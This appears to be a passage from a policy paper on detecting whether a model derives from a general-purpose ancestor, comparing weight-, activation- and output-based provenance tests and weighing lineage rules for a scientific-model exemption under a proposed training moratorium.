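A method called HuRef compares combinations of weights that stay the same when the arrangement changes. For example, passing a signal through a weight of 2 and then a weight of 3 multiplies it by 6, and so does passing it through weights of 4 and 1.5. HuRef applies the same principle to products of whole matrices.

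Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AWM*, find the matching order first. Their method has four steps.

1. Take the embeddings of every token that both vocabularies contain.
2. Pair each position in one model's embeddings with the most similar position in the other's, so that the total similarity is as high as possible. Allow for reversed signs.
3. Rearrange the first model's attention weights according to this pairing.
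4. Score how similar the attention weights are in each layer and average the scores. The scoring formula ignores rotations and changes of scale, and includes a correction that keeps scores for unrelated models near zero.

They tested it on 60 pairs of related models, ten for each of six kinds of change: fine-tuning, long further pre-training, reinforcement learning, adding images or sound, pruning (removing weights to shrink a model) and upcycling (copying a model's layers into the experts of a larger one). They also tested it on 90 unrelated pairs, which were all the possible pairs among ten independent models with 7 billion weights and among ten with 13 billion.

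The method classified all 150 pairs correctly and took less than 30 seconds per pair on one graphics card. Unrelated models never scored above 1.5 percent, and 16 descendants of Llama 2 all scored above 96 percent.

The gap was smaller for models that had changed more. The published statistics imply a score of about 38 percent for a version of Qwen with 7 billion weights that had trained on another 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code. They imply a score of only about 4 percent for a Llama model that its developer had cut from 8 billion weights to one billion.

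These results are encouraging for an inspection of Applicant A, because the Qwen model was trained on nearly 800 further tokens per weight, while A's protein run used less than one. But proteins are much less like English than code is, and the test pairs didn't include a model retrained on proteins.

The sample is also too small to establish a low rate of false alarms. If a method makes no errors on 90 independent pairs, its true rate could still be as high as 3.3 percent, since

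1 − 0.05^(1/90) ≈ 0.033.

That is the upper limit at 95 percent confidence, and it should be higher because the 90 pairs reuse the same 20 models. A regulator would want to repeat the test with hundreds of models, including scientific ones.

### When the vocabulary changes

Zeng and colleagues' method needs tokens that appear in both vocabularies. If A's developer replaced G's vocabulary with the twenty amino-acid letters, the two models would share at most twenty tokens, far too few to pair up thousands of positions.

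But ordinary training doesn't rearrange neurons, so the examiner could skip the pairing and compare the inner layers of A and G position by position. In the earlier merging example, protein training changed none of G's weights by more than 0.04. Differences that small across billions of weights would leave little doubt that A came from G.

### Methods that give a probability

In *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, Zhang and Goldstein (2026) calculate a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would match at least as well as the models being compared. A similarity score doesn't give this probability.

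Their method, MDIR, looks for the rotation that best lines up one model's embeddings with the other's. For a descendant, this rotation does little more than put positions in the right order, and often it does almost nothing. For unrelated models it is effectively random. A number t measures how closely the rotation resembles a simple reordering, with a maximum of n, the number of positions in each embedding. The p-value is then at most about

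n! × e^(−t²/2).

The factor n! is the number of possible orders. It makes the test stricter because the method picks the best one.

Zhang and Goldstein tried this on a Qwen model with half a billion weights and n = 896, which makes n! about e^5199. They deleted the model's embeddings, gave it a vocabulary from another model family and continued its training on web text. After 1.6 billion tokens, t was 94.5 and e^(−t²/2) was about e^(−4465). The product of n! and e^(−t²/2) was far above 1, so the test found no evidence of a link. After 12 billion tokens, t had risen to 325.9 and the p-value had dropped to about 10^(−20,806). The new embeddings had adapted to the old inner layers. This worked because the two vocabularies shared many words, which English and amino acid vocabularies don't.

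The mathematics of training helps explain why such links last. Rotating all of a model's internal coordinates together leaves its answers unchanged, so the gradient of the loss in that direction is zero. In the ideal case, training therefore never changes the orientation the model got from its random start. Common training programs don't exactly meet the conditions for this, but Zhang and Goldstein still found strong links after trillions of tokens of further training.

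MDIR can also trace individual layers. It showed that SOLAR-10.7B, an older Upstage model, consists of the first 24 layers of Mistral 7B followed by the last 24, as Upstage had reported. An examiner could use the same method on an applicant model that inherited only some of its layers.

A tiny p-value doesn't show which model came first, and Zhang and Goldstein say their method can't yet work out the order of descent within a family. The method also treats two models as related if they merely started from the same random weights. Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models, using two random starts and two data sets. Models with the same start showed a clear link, while models with the same data but different starts showed no significant link. A regulator who supplies the random seeds should therefore give each applicant a different seed.

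### The Pangu dispute

A dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion weights, centered on a much simpler statistic. In July 2025, a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed on GitHub that Huawei had upcycled the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group calculated the standard deviation, or spread, of the attention weights in each layer and found that it rose and fell through the layers of both models in a very similar way.

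Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim. It said it hadn't built Pangu Pro MoE by further training another company's model, and that it had made its own innovations in the design and trained the model on Huawei's Ascend chips. It acknowledged using some open-source code and said it had followed the licences.

HonestAGI's fingerprint reduces each weight matrix to a single number, so a model with 50 layers yields at most a few hundred numbers. Models with similar designs and training settings could plausibly produce similar curves, and Zeng and colleagues warn of false alarms. When they set the method's threshold to allow a false alarm rate of 1 percent, it recognised 8 of the 10 upcycled models in their collection, but only 3 of the 10 that had undergone long further pre-training.

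The statistic was a reason to investigate Pangu Pro MoE's origin, but not enough to establish it. A full comparison of the weights would be more informative, and is possible because Huawei published them. Zhang and Goldstein included the model in a set of 25 for comparison, but in February 2026 they still listed its origin as unclear.

### Comparing internal signals

An examiner can run the same texts through two models and compare their internal signals instead of their weights. REEF, one such method, checks whether texts that produce similar signals in one model also do so in the other. For example, if one model's signals for "cat" are close to those for "dog" and far from those for "bridge", REEF checks whether the other model shows the same pattern. The two models can have different sizes because REEF compares these patterns rather than individual neurons.

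Unrelated models often show the same pattern because they learned from similar text. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, unrelated pairs scored 42 to 47 percent on average with REEF, and some scored above 95 percent. At a threshold that allowed 1 percent false alarms, REEF found only 30 percent of descendants.

This would be a serious problem for D. Most protein models learn from the same few public databases, so two independently trained ones could easily have similar internal signals. A high score would therefore be weak evidence of shared ancestry unless independent protein models scored much lower.

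### Using outputs alone

Sometimes the examiner can only prompt a model and read its answers. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send many short random prompts to the suspect model and its possible parent, and count how often both give the same next token. They avoid prompts with an obvious continuation, because almost all models would continue those the same way.

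Unrelated models sometimes agree too, so the test includes control models that can't be ancestors of the suspect. Suppose the suspect agrees with G on 420 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 350. The standard test for a difference between two proportions gives

z = (0.42 − 0.35) ÷ √(2 × 0.385 × 0.615 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 3.2,

where 0.385 is the average of the two proportions. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would occur less than once in 1,000 trials. Each further control gets its own test, with stricter limits to allow for the number of tests, and the suspect counts as a descendant only if it agrees with G significantly more often than with every control.

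On more than 600 public models with up to 4 billion weights, the test found 80 to 90 percent of descendants, and 90 to 95 percent of its positive results were correct. Nikolić and colleagues warn that two independent models for the same specialty, such as medical diagnosis, may give similar answers. If the controls are all general models, that similarity will look like descent, so the controls for a protein model should be other protein models.

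*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) looks for shared mistakes, much as scholars do to work out which manuscript a scribe copied from. It selects 40 of 3,000 multiple-choice questions. The source model must answer each one wrongly and with confidence, whatever the order of the options, and an unrelated model must rarely choose the same wrong answer. In one example, a fine-tuned descendant of Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as its parent on 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated model did so on 10.

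Across 770 pairs of models, Stemma found 87.8 percent of the related pairs at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Nikolić and colleagues' test found 19.4 percent, largely because some models received plain prompts and others received chat-formatted ones. When Zhang and colleagues used plain prompts for every model, Stemma found 89.8 percent and the best rival method found 81.6 percent. An examiner should therefore use the same prompt format for every model.

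Neither test suits a protein model as it stands. D can't read multiple-choice questions, and A may answer every English prompt with amino acids even if most of its English is still in the weights. But the relearning test produces a copy of A that can write English again, so the examiner could run Stemma on that copy. If the copy repeated G's unusual mistakes, G would be the likely ancestor. Researchers would have to test known descendants to find out whether the mistakes survive both rounds of training.

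### Reported accuracy

The table gives the share of descendants that each method found at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The rows come from three collections of models, so only figures from the same collection can be compared.

| Method | What it compares | Zeng and colleagues' collection | Zhang and Goldstein's | Zhang and colleagues' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuRef | Weights | 86.7% | 94.3% | |
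| Zeng and colleagues | Weights | 100% | | |
| MDIR | Weights | | 100% | |
| HonestAGI's fingerprint | Spread of the weights | 75.0% | 99.2% | |
| REEF | Internal signals | 30.0% | 63.4% | |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Outputs | | | 19.4% |
| Stemma | Outputs | | | 87.8% |

The older methods did better on Zhang and Goldstein's collection, the public benchmark LeaFBench, probably because it contains no pruned or upscaled models. HuRef detected every fine-tuned model in Zeng and colleagues' collection but only half of those given long further pre-training. The methods' own developers reported both perfect scores and Stemma's lead, so a regulator should arrange an independent comparison before choosing a method.

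### How many accusations would be wrong

Even an accurate test can produce many false accusations if few applicants are hiding a model's ancestry. Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 applications, 50 of them for undeclared descendants of general models, and uses a test that detects 90 percent of descendants and wrongly flags 2 percent of other models.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
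| Undeclared descendants | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Other models | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

About 30 percent of the flagged applicants are innocent. If only 10 of the 1,000 applications were for undeclared descendants, the test would flag 9 of them and about 20 models from honest applicants, so more than two thirds of its flags would be wrong. The 90 to 95 percent figure for correct positive results doesn't carry over to a regulator's work because it depends on what share of the tested models were descendants.

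The examiner also has to compare each application with many possible ancestors. By mid-2025, as many as 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. If each comparison has a 1 percent false-alarm rate and errors are independent, an honest applicant has a 63 percent chance of matching at least one of 100 models by accident (1 − 0.99^100).

A strict p-value limit avoids this. If the limit is one in 10 billion for each comparison, 100 comparisons raise the risk of a false match to only one in 100 million. MDIR's results allow such a limit, because Zhang and Goldstein got the same classifications on LeaFBench with any threshold from 0.001 down to about 10^(−125,000). The p-value calculation assumes that unrelated embeddings line up at random, so a regulator should check it on many models known to be independent.

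A flag should therefore lead to a second test based on different evidence. If the regulator follows an output test with a weight comparison that has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, and the two tests' errors are independent, the second test would flag 0.19 of the 19 innocent applicants on average. A second output test would be less useful, because two models that agree by coincidence on one set of questions may well agree on another. Zhang and colleagues say that nobody should use Stemma's scores as the only basis for enforcement. An applicant should be able to answer a flag with training records, as Upstage did.

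### Recognising a merged model

The methods that compare weights should easily link Applicant C to G, because C still contains all of G. But the link alone wouldn't show whether C was a merged model or an ordinary fine-tuned one.

If the examiner also has A and the chat-tuned model, they can work out the recipe. Let p and c again stand for the changes from protein training and chat tuning, and look for two numbers, u and v, such that

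C − G = u·p + v·c.

For the three weights in the earlier example, C − G is (0.005, 0.025, −0.02), p is (0.03, 0, −0.04) and c is (−0.02, 0.05, 0). The second weight gives v = 0.025 ÷ 0.05 = ½, and the third gives u = 0.02 ÷ 0.04 = ½. Both fractions also fit the first weight, because ½ × 0.03 − ½ × 0.02 = 0.005. If the same two fractions fit billions of weights, the examiner can be confident that C is an average of the two models. Further training after the merge would make the fit less exact.

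When one parent is missing, the calculation leaves some changes unexplained. With only G and A, for example, the examiner would find half of A's changes and other changes that the applicant should then have to explain.

Zeng and colleagues also tested other ways of reusing a model's parts. They linked all ten upcycled models to their ancestors, as well as all ten language models that developers had extended to handle images or sound. This suggests that an examiner could recognise G inside a larger system, provided they compared each part separately.

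### Students that started from random weights

Weight comparisons can't detect that Applicant B's model derives from G, because it never had any of G's weights. Zhang and Goldstein's experiment with four small models supports this: models that started from different random weights showed no significant link, even when trained on the same data. If B's model did match G, the two probably started from the same random weights.

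A student model imitates its teacher's outputs, so comparing outputs is more promising than comparing weights. Stemma's collection includes distilled models, but its 87.8 percent detection rate is for fine-tuned, merged, compressed and distilled models combined. Many public distilled models also began from trained weights, so the rate is little evidence of how well Stemma would detect a student like B.

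Similar outputs don't prove that one model was distilled from another. Zhang and Goldstein cite evidence that independently developed language models give nearly identical answers to many open-ended prompts. Models can also agree because they learned from the same documents.

For B, an examiner could apply Stemma's idea to proteins and look for patterns where G's sequences differ from natural ones. Suppose leucine follows a certain pattern of amino acids 60 percent of the time in measured proteins but 70 percent of the time in G's. If B gives leucine a 69 percent probability there, and is similarly close to G on many other patterns where G departs from nature, B was probably trained on sequences that G generated. The controls would have to be models trained on the same measured databases, because a bias in those databases could affect both G and a model that never used G's output.

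This method is a proposal, and its error rate is unknown. It would also show only that B learned about proteins from G, not whether B gained any of G's general ability. The sources of the training records and the teacher company's account logs are still better evidence.

### Ancestors that nobody can examine

Every method in this section compares a model with a named candidate ancestor. If a company keeps G's weights private and doesn't let outsiders query G, the examiner has nothing to compare A with. A negative result means only that the applicant's model doesn't match any of the models tested. The relearning test is useful here because it tests for general ability and doesn't require access to the ancestor.

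A regulator could reduce this gap by requiring the developers of large general models to cooperate. For a test like Stemma, G's owner would only have to supply 40 questions with G's answers. A weight comparison needs G's weights, but it could run on the isolated computers that Shavit proposed for checking training records, so neither developer would see the other's weights.

The weights of the Qwen model were still recognisable after training on 5.5 trillion further tokens, but a link may not survive every kind of training. Nikolić and colleagues expect tests of outputs to miss a model's descent after heavy retraining. Most published error rates also apply only if the developer hasn't deliberately disguised the model, so a dishonest applicant may be harder to catch than those rates indicate.

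A model can also remain recognizably related to G after losing the abilities that made the link matter. If it still matches G after very long training on proteins, the match proves that it descends from G but not that it can still write English or software. Whoever writes the exemption has to decide whether ancestry alone should disqualify such a model.

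## Deciding how far back the rule should reach

A rule that disqualifies models for their ancestry will exclude some that no longer have any general ability, while a rule that ignores ancestry will exempt some whose general ability is only hidden. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes a similar tension in deciding when countries should relax a treaty's limits. Finke wants the conditions for doing so to be accurate, so that they track the real risk even when companies try to game them, and verifiable, so that all parties can agree on whether they have been met. These two aims generally conflict, for exemptions as well as for treaties.

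### Five possible rules

The outcomes given here for the four applicants are predictions from the evidence on training, distillation and merging.

A final-run rule is the easiest to verify but the least accurate. All four applicants pass it, so it wrongly excludes almost no one, but it misses everything that came from G.

Under a cumulative-compute rule, a model trained on scientific data is exempt only if all the compute behind it stays below a cap. That cap is hard to set. At 10^24 FLOP, A and C fail because their totals include G's training, but the genome model Evo 2 fails too, at 2.25×10^24. Since 10^24 is also the ordinary limit in the MIRI draft, an exemption with that cap would do little except reduce paperwork. A cap of 10^25 would admit Evo 2, but also A and C. Only a cap between 2.25×10^24 and 3.05×10^24 would admit Evo 2 and exclude A and C, and a general model slightly smaller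 than G would still fall below it, because a compute total doesn't reflect whether the training data were genomes or web pages.

B's result depends on whether G's training counts. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) shows how to include a teacher in the total by adding the compute used to train it and to produce the probabilities the student learns from. With both included, the most efficient teacher for a small student was only slightly larger than the student, and most of the compute went into training the student and running the teacher. A developer who had to count G's training would therefore be unlikely to choose G as a teacher for B. G is attractive because someone has already trained it for another purpose.

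Developers might also ask to divide a teacher's compute among its students. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) divides energy use this way, assigning each of N students that share one set of teacher outputs 1/N of the energy used to produce them. That makes sense for energy accounting but not for an exemption. If 1,000 students shared G's protein records, each one's share of the compute used to train G and generate the records would be about 3×10^21 FLOP, and B's total would fall from 3.06×10^24 to 5.3×10^22 FLOP. B would still have learned just as much from G, so the regulator should count the full amount toward every student's total.

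A clean-lineage rule requires a random start, declared teachers that would themselves qualify, and no general ancestor. Of the four applicants, only D passes. A model fine-tuned from ESM-2 could also pass, if someone can show that ESM-2 began from random weights. The inspector needs a training transcript for every generation and has to trace the data back to laboratories. The rule wrongly excludes honest developers whose records are incomplete, and it excludes B even if B gained no general ability from G. It misses undeclared teachers and any general ability that a model learns from the listed data. The latter is a real possibility if the annex includes biological papers.

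A list of approved ancestors would extend the register suggested earlier from old models to new ones. Applicants may start from a listed model or learn from its outputs. Otherwise, they must start from random weights and use measured data. D passes and the others fail, as under the clean-lineage rule, but a developer who starts from a listed model has much less to prove.

The disadvantage is that a mistake in the list spreads to every descendant. Lee (2026), in *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models*, reports that Alibaba's Qwen family was the basis for 46.8 percent of the 1,845 models that Korean developers published between January and August on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The count isn't limited to scientific models, but if scientific developers also concentrate on a few starting points, one wrong entry could affect hundreds of models.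 The list could also become political. Chinese models were the basis for 49.3 percent of the Korean models and American ones for 35.9 percent, and under the MIRI draft the United States and China could each veto the other's entries.

A capability test measures only what the model can do or quickly relearn, regardless of its ancestry. D passes, and B probably does too. A and C should fail a relearning test, but might pass a test of their answers alone. The main problem is timing, because a moratorium requires permission before a run and the test needs a finished model. The inspector could test the weights that the run will start from, and A would fail because its starting weights are G's. But if a run starts from random weights, testing them can't show what the model will later learn from a teacher.

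| Rule | Applicants it exempts | Evidence needed | Wrongly excludes | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final run | A, B, C, D | Data and code of the last run | Almost no one | Everything inherited from general models |
| Cumulative compute, cap of 10^24 FLOP | D, and B if teachers' training doesn't count | Compute records for every ancestor | Large scientific models such as Evo 2 | General ancestors below the cap |
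| Cumulative compute, cap of 10^25 FLOP | A, B, C, D | Compute records for every ancestor | Only the very largest scientific models | A's and C's inheritance from G |
| Clean lineage | D | Transcripts for every generation, sources of all data | Developers without records, harmless students of general models | Undeclared teachers, general ability learned from the listed data |
| Approved ancestors | D | Hash of the starting file, or proof of a random start, and sources of all data | Developers who start from a suitable but unlisted model | Mistakes in the list, undeclared teachers |
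| Capability test | D, probably B, and A and C if the test is weak | A relearning test with matched controls | Honest models that happen to learn general text quickly | Abilities that developers have hidden or the test doesn't cover |

### The case against looking at ancestry

If anyone can download G, denying A an exemption won't stop someone who wants a model that writes software, because they can use G. It will only make A harder to develop for the biologists who need it. Scher and colleagues, whose draft focuses on training, write that if a model could cause a catastrophe merely by being used, governments would have to control its use as well. If G were that dangerous, it would make more sense to start by controlling the use of G than with a rule about protein models.

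A's protein run probably adds little general ability to what G already had. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos cite research showing that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) also report in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that verified cases of harm from modified models are surprisingly scarce, though they suggest this may be because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm.

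A lineage rule would also have drawbacks. OpenAI's GPT-4b micro and Google and Yale's C2S-Scale couldn't get an exemption, because both began as general language models. Retraining them from random weights might not be possible under the exemption either. Their ability to read English comes at least partly from the models they were built from, and replacing it would take a great deal of general text, which the exemption forbids. Williams and colleagues warn that regulation can fall hardest on small developers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* similarly explains that the EU's threshold for modified models is high so that the vast majority of developers can build on existing models without an excessive burden.

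Public scientific databases already contain some machine-written data. If one such record were enough to disqualify a model, D might fail too, and each year fewer new data sets would be clean enough to use.

### What the exemption newly allows

The argument that G already exists depends on G's weights being public. If G's owner offers it only through a website with safeguards, a developer who published A's weights would give everyone something close to G without the safeguards.

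Even if G is public, the argument holds only if the exemption allows little that the ordinary rules forbid. The table applies the MIRI draft's limits to protein training runs of different sizes that start from G, assuming the exemption has no compute limit.

| Protein run on top of G | G's share of total training compute | Under the ordinary rules | With the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×10^21 FLOP | 99.8% | Legal without approval | No change |
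| 5×10^22 FLOP | 98% | Legal with approval | Legal without approval |
| 5×10^23 FLOP | 86% | Banned | Legal |
| 10^25 FLOP | 23% | Banned | Legal |

The objection to a lineage rule seems right below 10^23 FLOP, because A's developer could get permission for the protein run anyway and refusing the exemption would mostly create paperwork. Above 10^23 FLOP, the exemption would lead to models that no one could otherwise legally train, and G's existence is little evidence of whether those models would be safe.

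One concern is that further training might strengthen what the model inherited. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues of techniques for improving finished models. Most raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent of the original training compute. With under 3×10^22 FLOP of fine-tuning, G could therefore match a model trained with 1.5×10^25 FLOP, at least on the tasks that the technique targeted.

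But those techniques were meant to improve language models at their usual work, and a run on amino-acid letters has a different purpose. The evidence on scientific data is mixed. For example, protein pre-training made one model worse at a language-like task, while training on abstract grid patterns helped other models learn language faster. There is little reason to expect that a run of A's size on sequences alone would improve G's English or programming.

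For much larger runs, how far back the rule should reach depends on which kinds of data the annex lists. A run of 10^25 FLOP on a model with 100 billion weights would use about 17 trillion tokens, almost twice as many as Evo 2's developers used. A developer who needs that much data will be tempted to ask the regulator to add scientific papers, laboratory notes and computer code to the list. If the regulator agrees, the exemption would allow developers to train a general model on very large amounts of text and code, which could well make it more capable in general. A drafter who wants a broad annex therefore needs a strict lineage rule.

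The other concern is that general and scientific skills could be more dangerous together than apart. A model that can read the literature, plan an experiment and design a protein might help someone who couldn't do any of these alone. Williams and colleagues note that a legitimate improvement to a model can also make it more useful for causing harm. This concern doesn't depend much on scale, since a fairly small training run on protein data might be enough to combine the skills.

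A lineage rule only partly addresses this. Below 10^23 FLOP, a developer can train a model like A under the ordinary rules, and at any scale a developer can connect D to G with a router. A separate biosecurity review would cover both cases. Above 10^23 FLOP, a lineage rule does help, because it stops developers from using the exemption to put far more protein skill into a general model than the ordinary limits allow.

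It therefore makes sense to apply the lineage conditions only where the exemption allows something that the ordinary rules forbid. Under the MIRI draft, this means runs above 10^23 FLOP on models that predate the agreement, and runs above 10^24 FLOP on new ones. For smaller runs, the applicant would only need to declare the starting weights and teachers. This also reduces the burden on developers of models like GPT-4b micro. They could keep using their models, train them further up to the ordinary limit, and ask for a medical technology carve-out if they needed more.

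### How many generations of teachers to count

The clause suggested earlier, that every teacher must itself qualify for the exemption, covers every earlier generation of teachers. Checking only direct teachers would leave fewer records to find and inspect, but developers could easily get around that rule. B's developer could use G's protein records to train a small model from random weights, then use the small model to write B's records. B's only direct teacher would be a protein model with a random start, and G would no longer appear on the form.

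Little general ability seems likely to survive even one such transfer, let alone two. Weights, however, can carry an ability through many rounds of fine-tuning. A reasonable compromise is to trace weights all the way back to a random start or an approved ancestor, and teachers only until the chain reaches an approved model or database.

The exemption must also define what counts as ancestry. The European Commission doesn't count compute that improved a model only by teaching people something, such as experiments that led to a better training method. The exemption shouldn't either, or nearly every model would count as a descendant of nearly every earlier one. The Commission also leaves out the training of reward models, which score a model's answers during its training. The exemption should count reward models as ancestors, because they can still pass on traits by scoring answers.

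G probably shouldn't count as an ancestor of D just because it wrote the program that trained D. An inspector can read the program and confirm that it contains no weights or training records and doesn't call another model.

### A minimum contribution

Some ancestors contribute too little to matter, but a percentage cutoff for inherited weights would reward developers for doing more of the training that the moratorium is supposed to restrict. Suppose the rule ignores any general ancestor that accounts for less than 1 percent of a model's total training compute. A's developer could then qualify by training on proteins until the total passed 3×10^26 FLOP, which is 300 times the ordinary limit in the MIRI draft.

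An absolute minimum avoids this. The regulator could ignore a general ancestor if all the training behind it, including that of its own ancestors and teachers, came to less than 10^22 FLOP. Scher and colleagues report that models trained at about this scale have so far appeared harmless. The compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year, so the minimum would have to fall at the same rate, reaching 10^22 ÷ 27, or about 4×10^20 FLOP, after three years. Applicants should still name these small ancestors and keep their transcripts so that an inspector can check the total.

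The rule needs a minimum for generated data too, because D's developer can't be sure that a public database contains only measurements. If it allowed 1 percent, 830 million of D's 83 billion tokens could come from a model. A choice among 20 amino acids carries at most about 4.3 bits, so those tokens could hold at most about 3.6 billion bits, even if G wrote all of them. That is 1 to 2 percent of what G can store, using the earlier estimate of 2 to 4 bits per weight.

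The rule should set a maximum number of tokens as well as a percentage, because 1 percent of the 17 trillion tokens in the larger run is 170 billion, about twice D's entire data set. The allowance should cover only sequences, because a model could learn some English directly from 830 million tokens of machine-written prose.

### Models from before the agreement

Arms-control treaties are of limited help with older models. Scher and colleagues cite two as precedents for their limits on training. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 named the ships that the naval powers had to scrap, and the 1991 START treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than 4,000 warheads each. Both treaties restricted weapons by size and number, not by where they came from. Governments could also confirm that a ship was gone, but they can't recall a model that thousands of people have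 downloaded.

A rule can therefore only limit further training of older models. If the regulator had a list of approved ancestors, it could lift the MIRI draft's cap of 10^23 FLOP for Evo 2 and keep it for G.

According to the European Commission, providers of general-purpose models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They don't have to retrain their models or make them unlearn data if this is impossible for things done in the past, if information about the training data is missing, or if retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden. But they have to disclose and justify any such case.

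An exemption from a moratorium can be stricter, because a model without one can still be used and trained within the ordinary limits. If no one can establish an older model's ancestry, the regulator should leave it off the approved list, even if there is a good reason the records are missing.

If legislators announce in June that models finished before the following January will get easier treatment, developers will hurry to finish models by December. The date of the announcement would be a better cut-off. To show that a model existed by then, a developer would need a public copy or a hash that an independent body had already timestamped.

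### Who has to prove what

In the EU, a provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can argue that it doesn't pose systemic risk, but the European Commission expects the provider to supply the evidence, and the provider's duties continue while the Commission considers it. The Commission also won't reclassify a model because of its safeguards, since in its view the underlying risk remains. An exemption for science should work the same way. A's developer shouldn't be able to qualify by adding a filter that lets only amino-acid letters through.

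The MIRI draft takes a similar approach to hardware. Scher and colleagues would treat a broken or decommissioned AI chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction. A regulator could likewise presume that a model still has its general ancestor's abilities until the applicant shows otherwise. A low ratio in a relearning test wouldn't be enough on its own to rebut that presumption.

If the whole burden of proof falls on applicants, they may not have the evidence to meet it. Williams and colleagues point out that developers who modify someone else's model often know little about how it was made. EU law requires providers to tell companies that build on their models about the type and origin of the training data. But according to the European Commission, providers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from this duty, although they must still publish a summary of their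 training data. Many small laboratories use open models, so they may have only that summary.

Dividing the burden of proof would be fairer. The applicant would prove what happened in its own training run and which file it started from. The ancestor's developer would prove the ancestor's history once, when applying to have it listed. If that developer refused or had no records, the ancestor would stay off the list and the applicant could still train within the ordinary limits.

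A regulator should need more than a flag from an ancestry test to revoke an exemption. The European Commission sends providers a draft of its decision and lets them see their file before it rejects their arguments. A developer at risk of losing an exemption should have the same rights.

### When an ancestor comes to light later

An inspector might discover two years later that an exempt protein model began as a copy of G. EU law offers a way to treat honest mistakes and concealment differently. If the European Commission decides on its own initiative that a model below the compute threshold poses systemic risk, the provider's extra duties start when it learns of the decision. But if the model was above the threshold and the provider failed to report it, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, and the Commission can impose a fine. The Commission can also reverse an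 earlier decision that favoured a provider if it was based on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

An exemption could follow the same pattern. A developer who relied on a wrong entry in the approved list would lose the exemption from the day the regulator gave notice. A developer who hid G would lose it from the start, so every run above the ordinary limits would have been illegal.

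This distinction would matter a great deal under the MIRI draft, because Scher and colleagues would presume that any unauthorised development above the limits aims to create superintelligence. To protect biologists who made an honest mistake, the exemption should state that a certificate obtained in good faith counts as authorisation for all training completed before the regulator withdrew it. If a run is still in progress at that point, the draft's rule for newly discovered runs above the limits would work well. The government would report the run and halt it, and training would resume only with the technical body's approval.

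The regulator also needs a rule for the model's descendants. If ESM-2 were on the approved list and turned out to have a general ancestor, the exempt status of all 58 fine-tuned versions in Epoch AI's survey would be in doubt. The regulator could suspend further exempt training that starts from them, let people keep using them, and decide case by case whether any could be listed again.

The suspension would have to start quickly. The MIRI draft lets the technical body's Director-General change compute limits immediately when a delay would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it. This power doesn't cover individual certificates, so a drafter would have to extend it to them.

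Developers of descendant models should also be able to appeal as soon as they have test results or records to show. In the EU, a provider has to wait at least six months before asking the European Commission to reconsider its decision that a model poses systemic risk, which would be a long time for a laboratory that had done nothing wrong.
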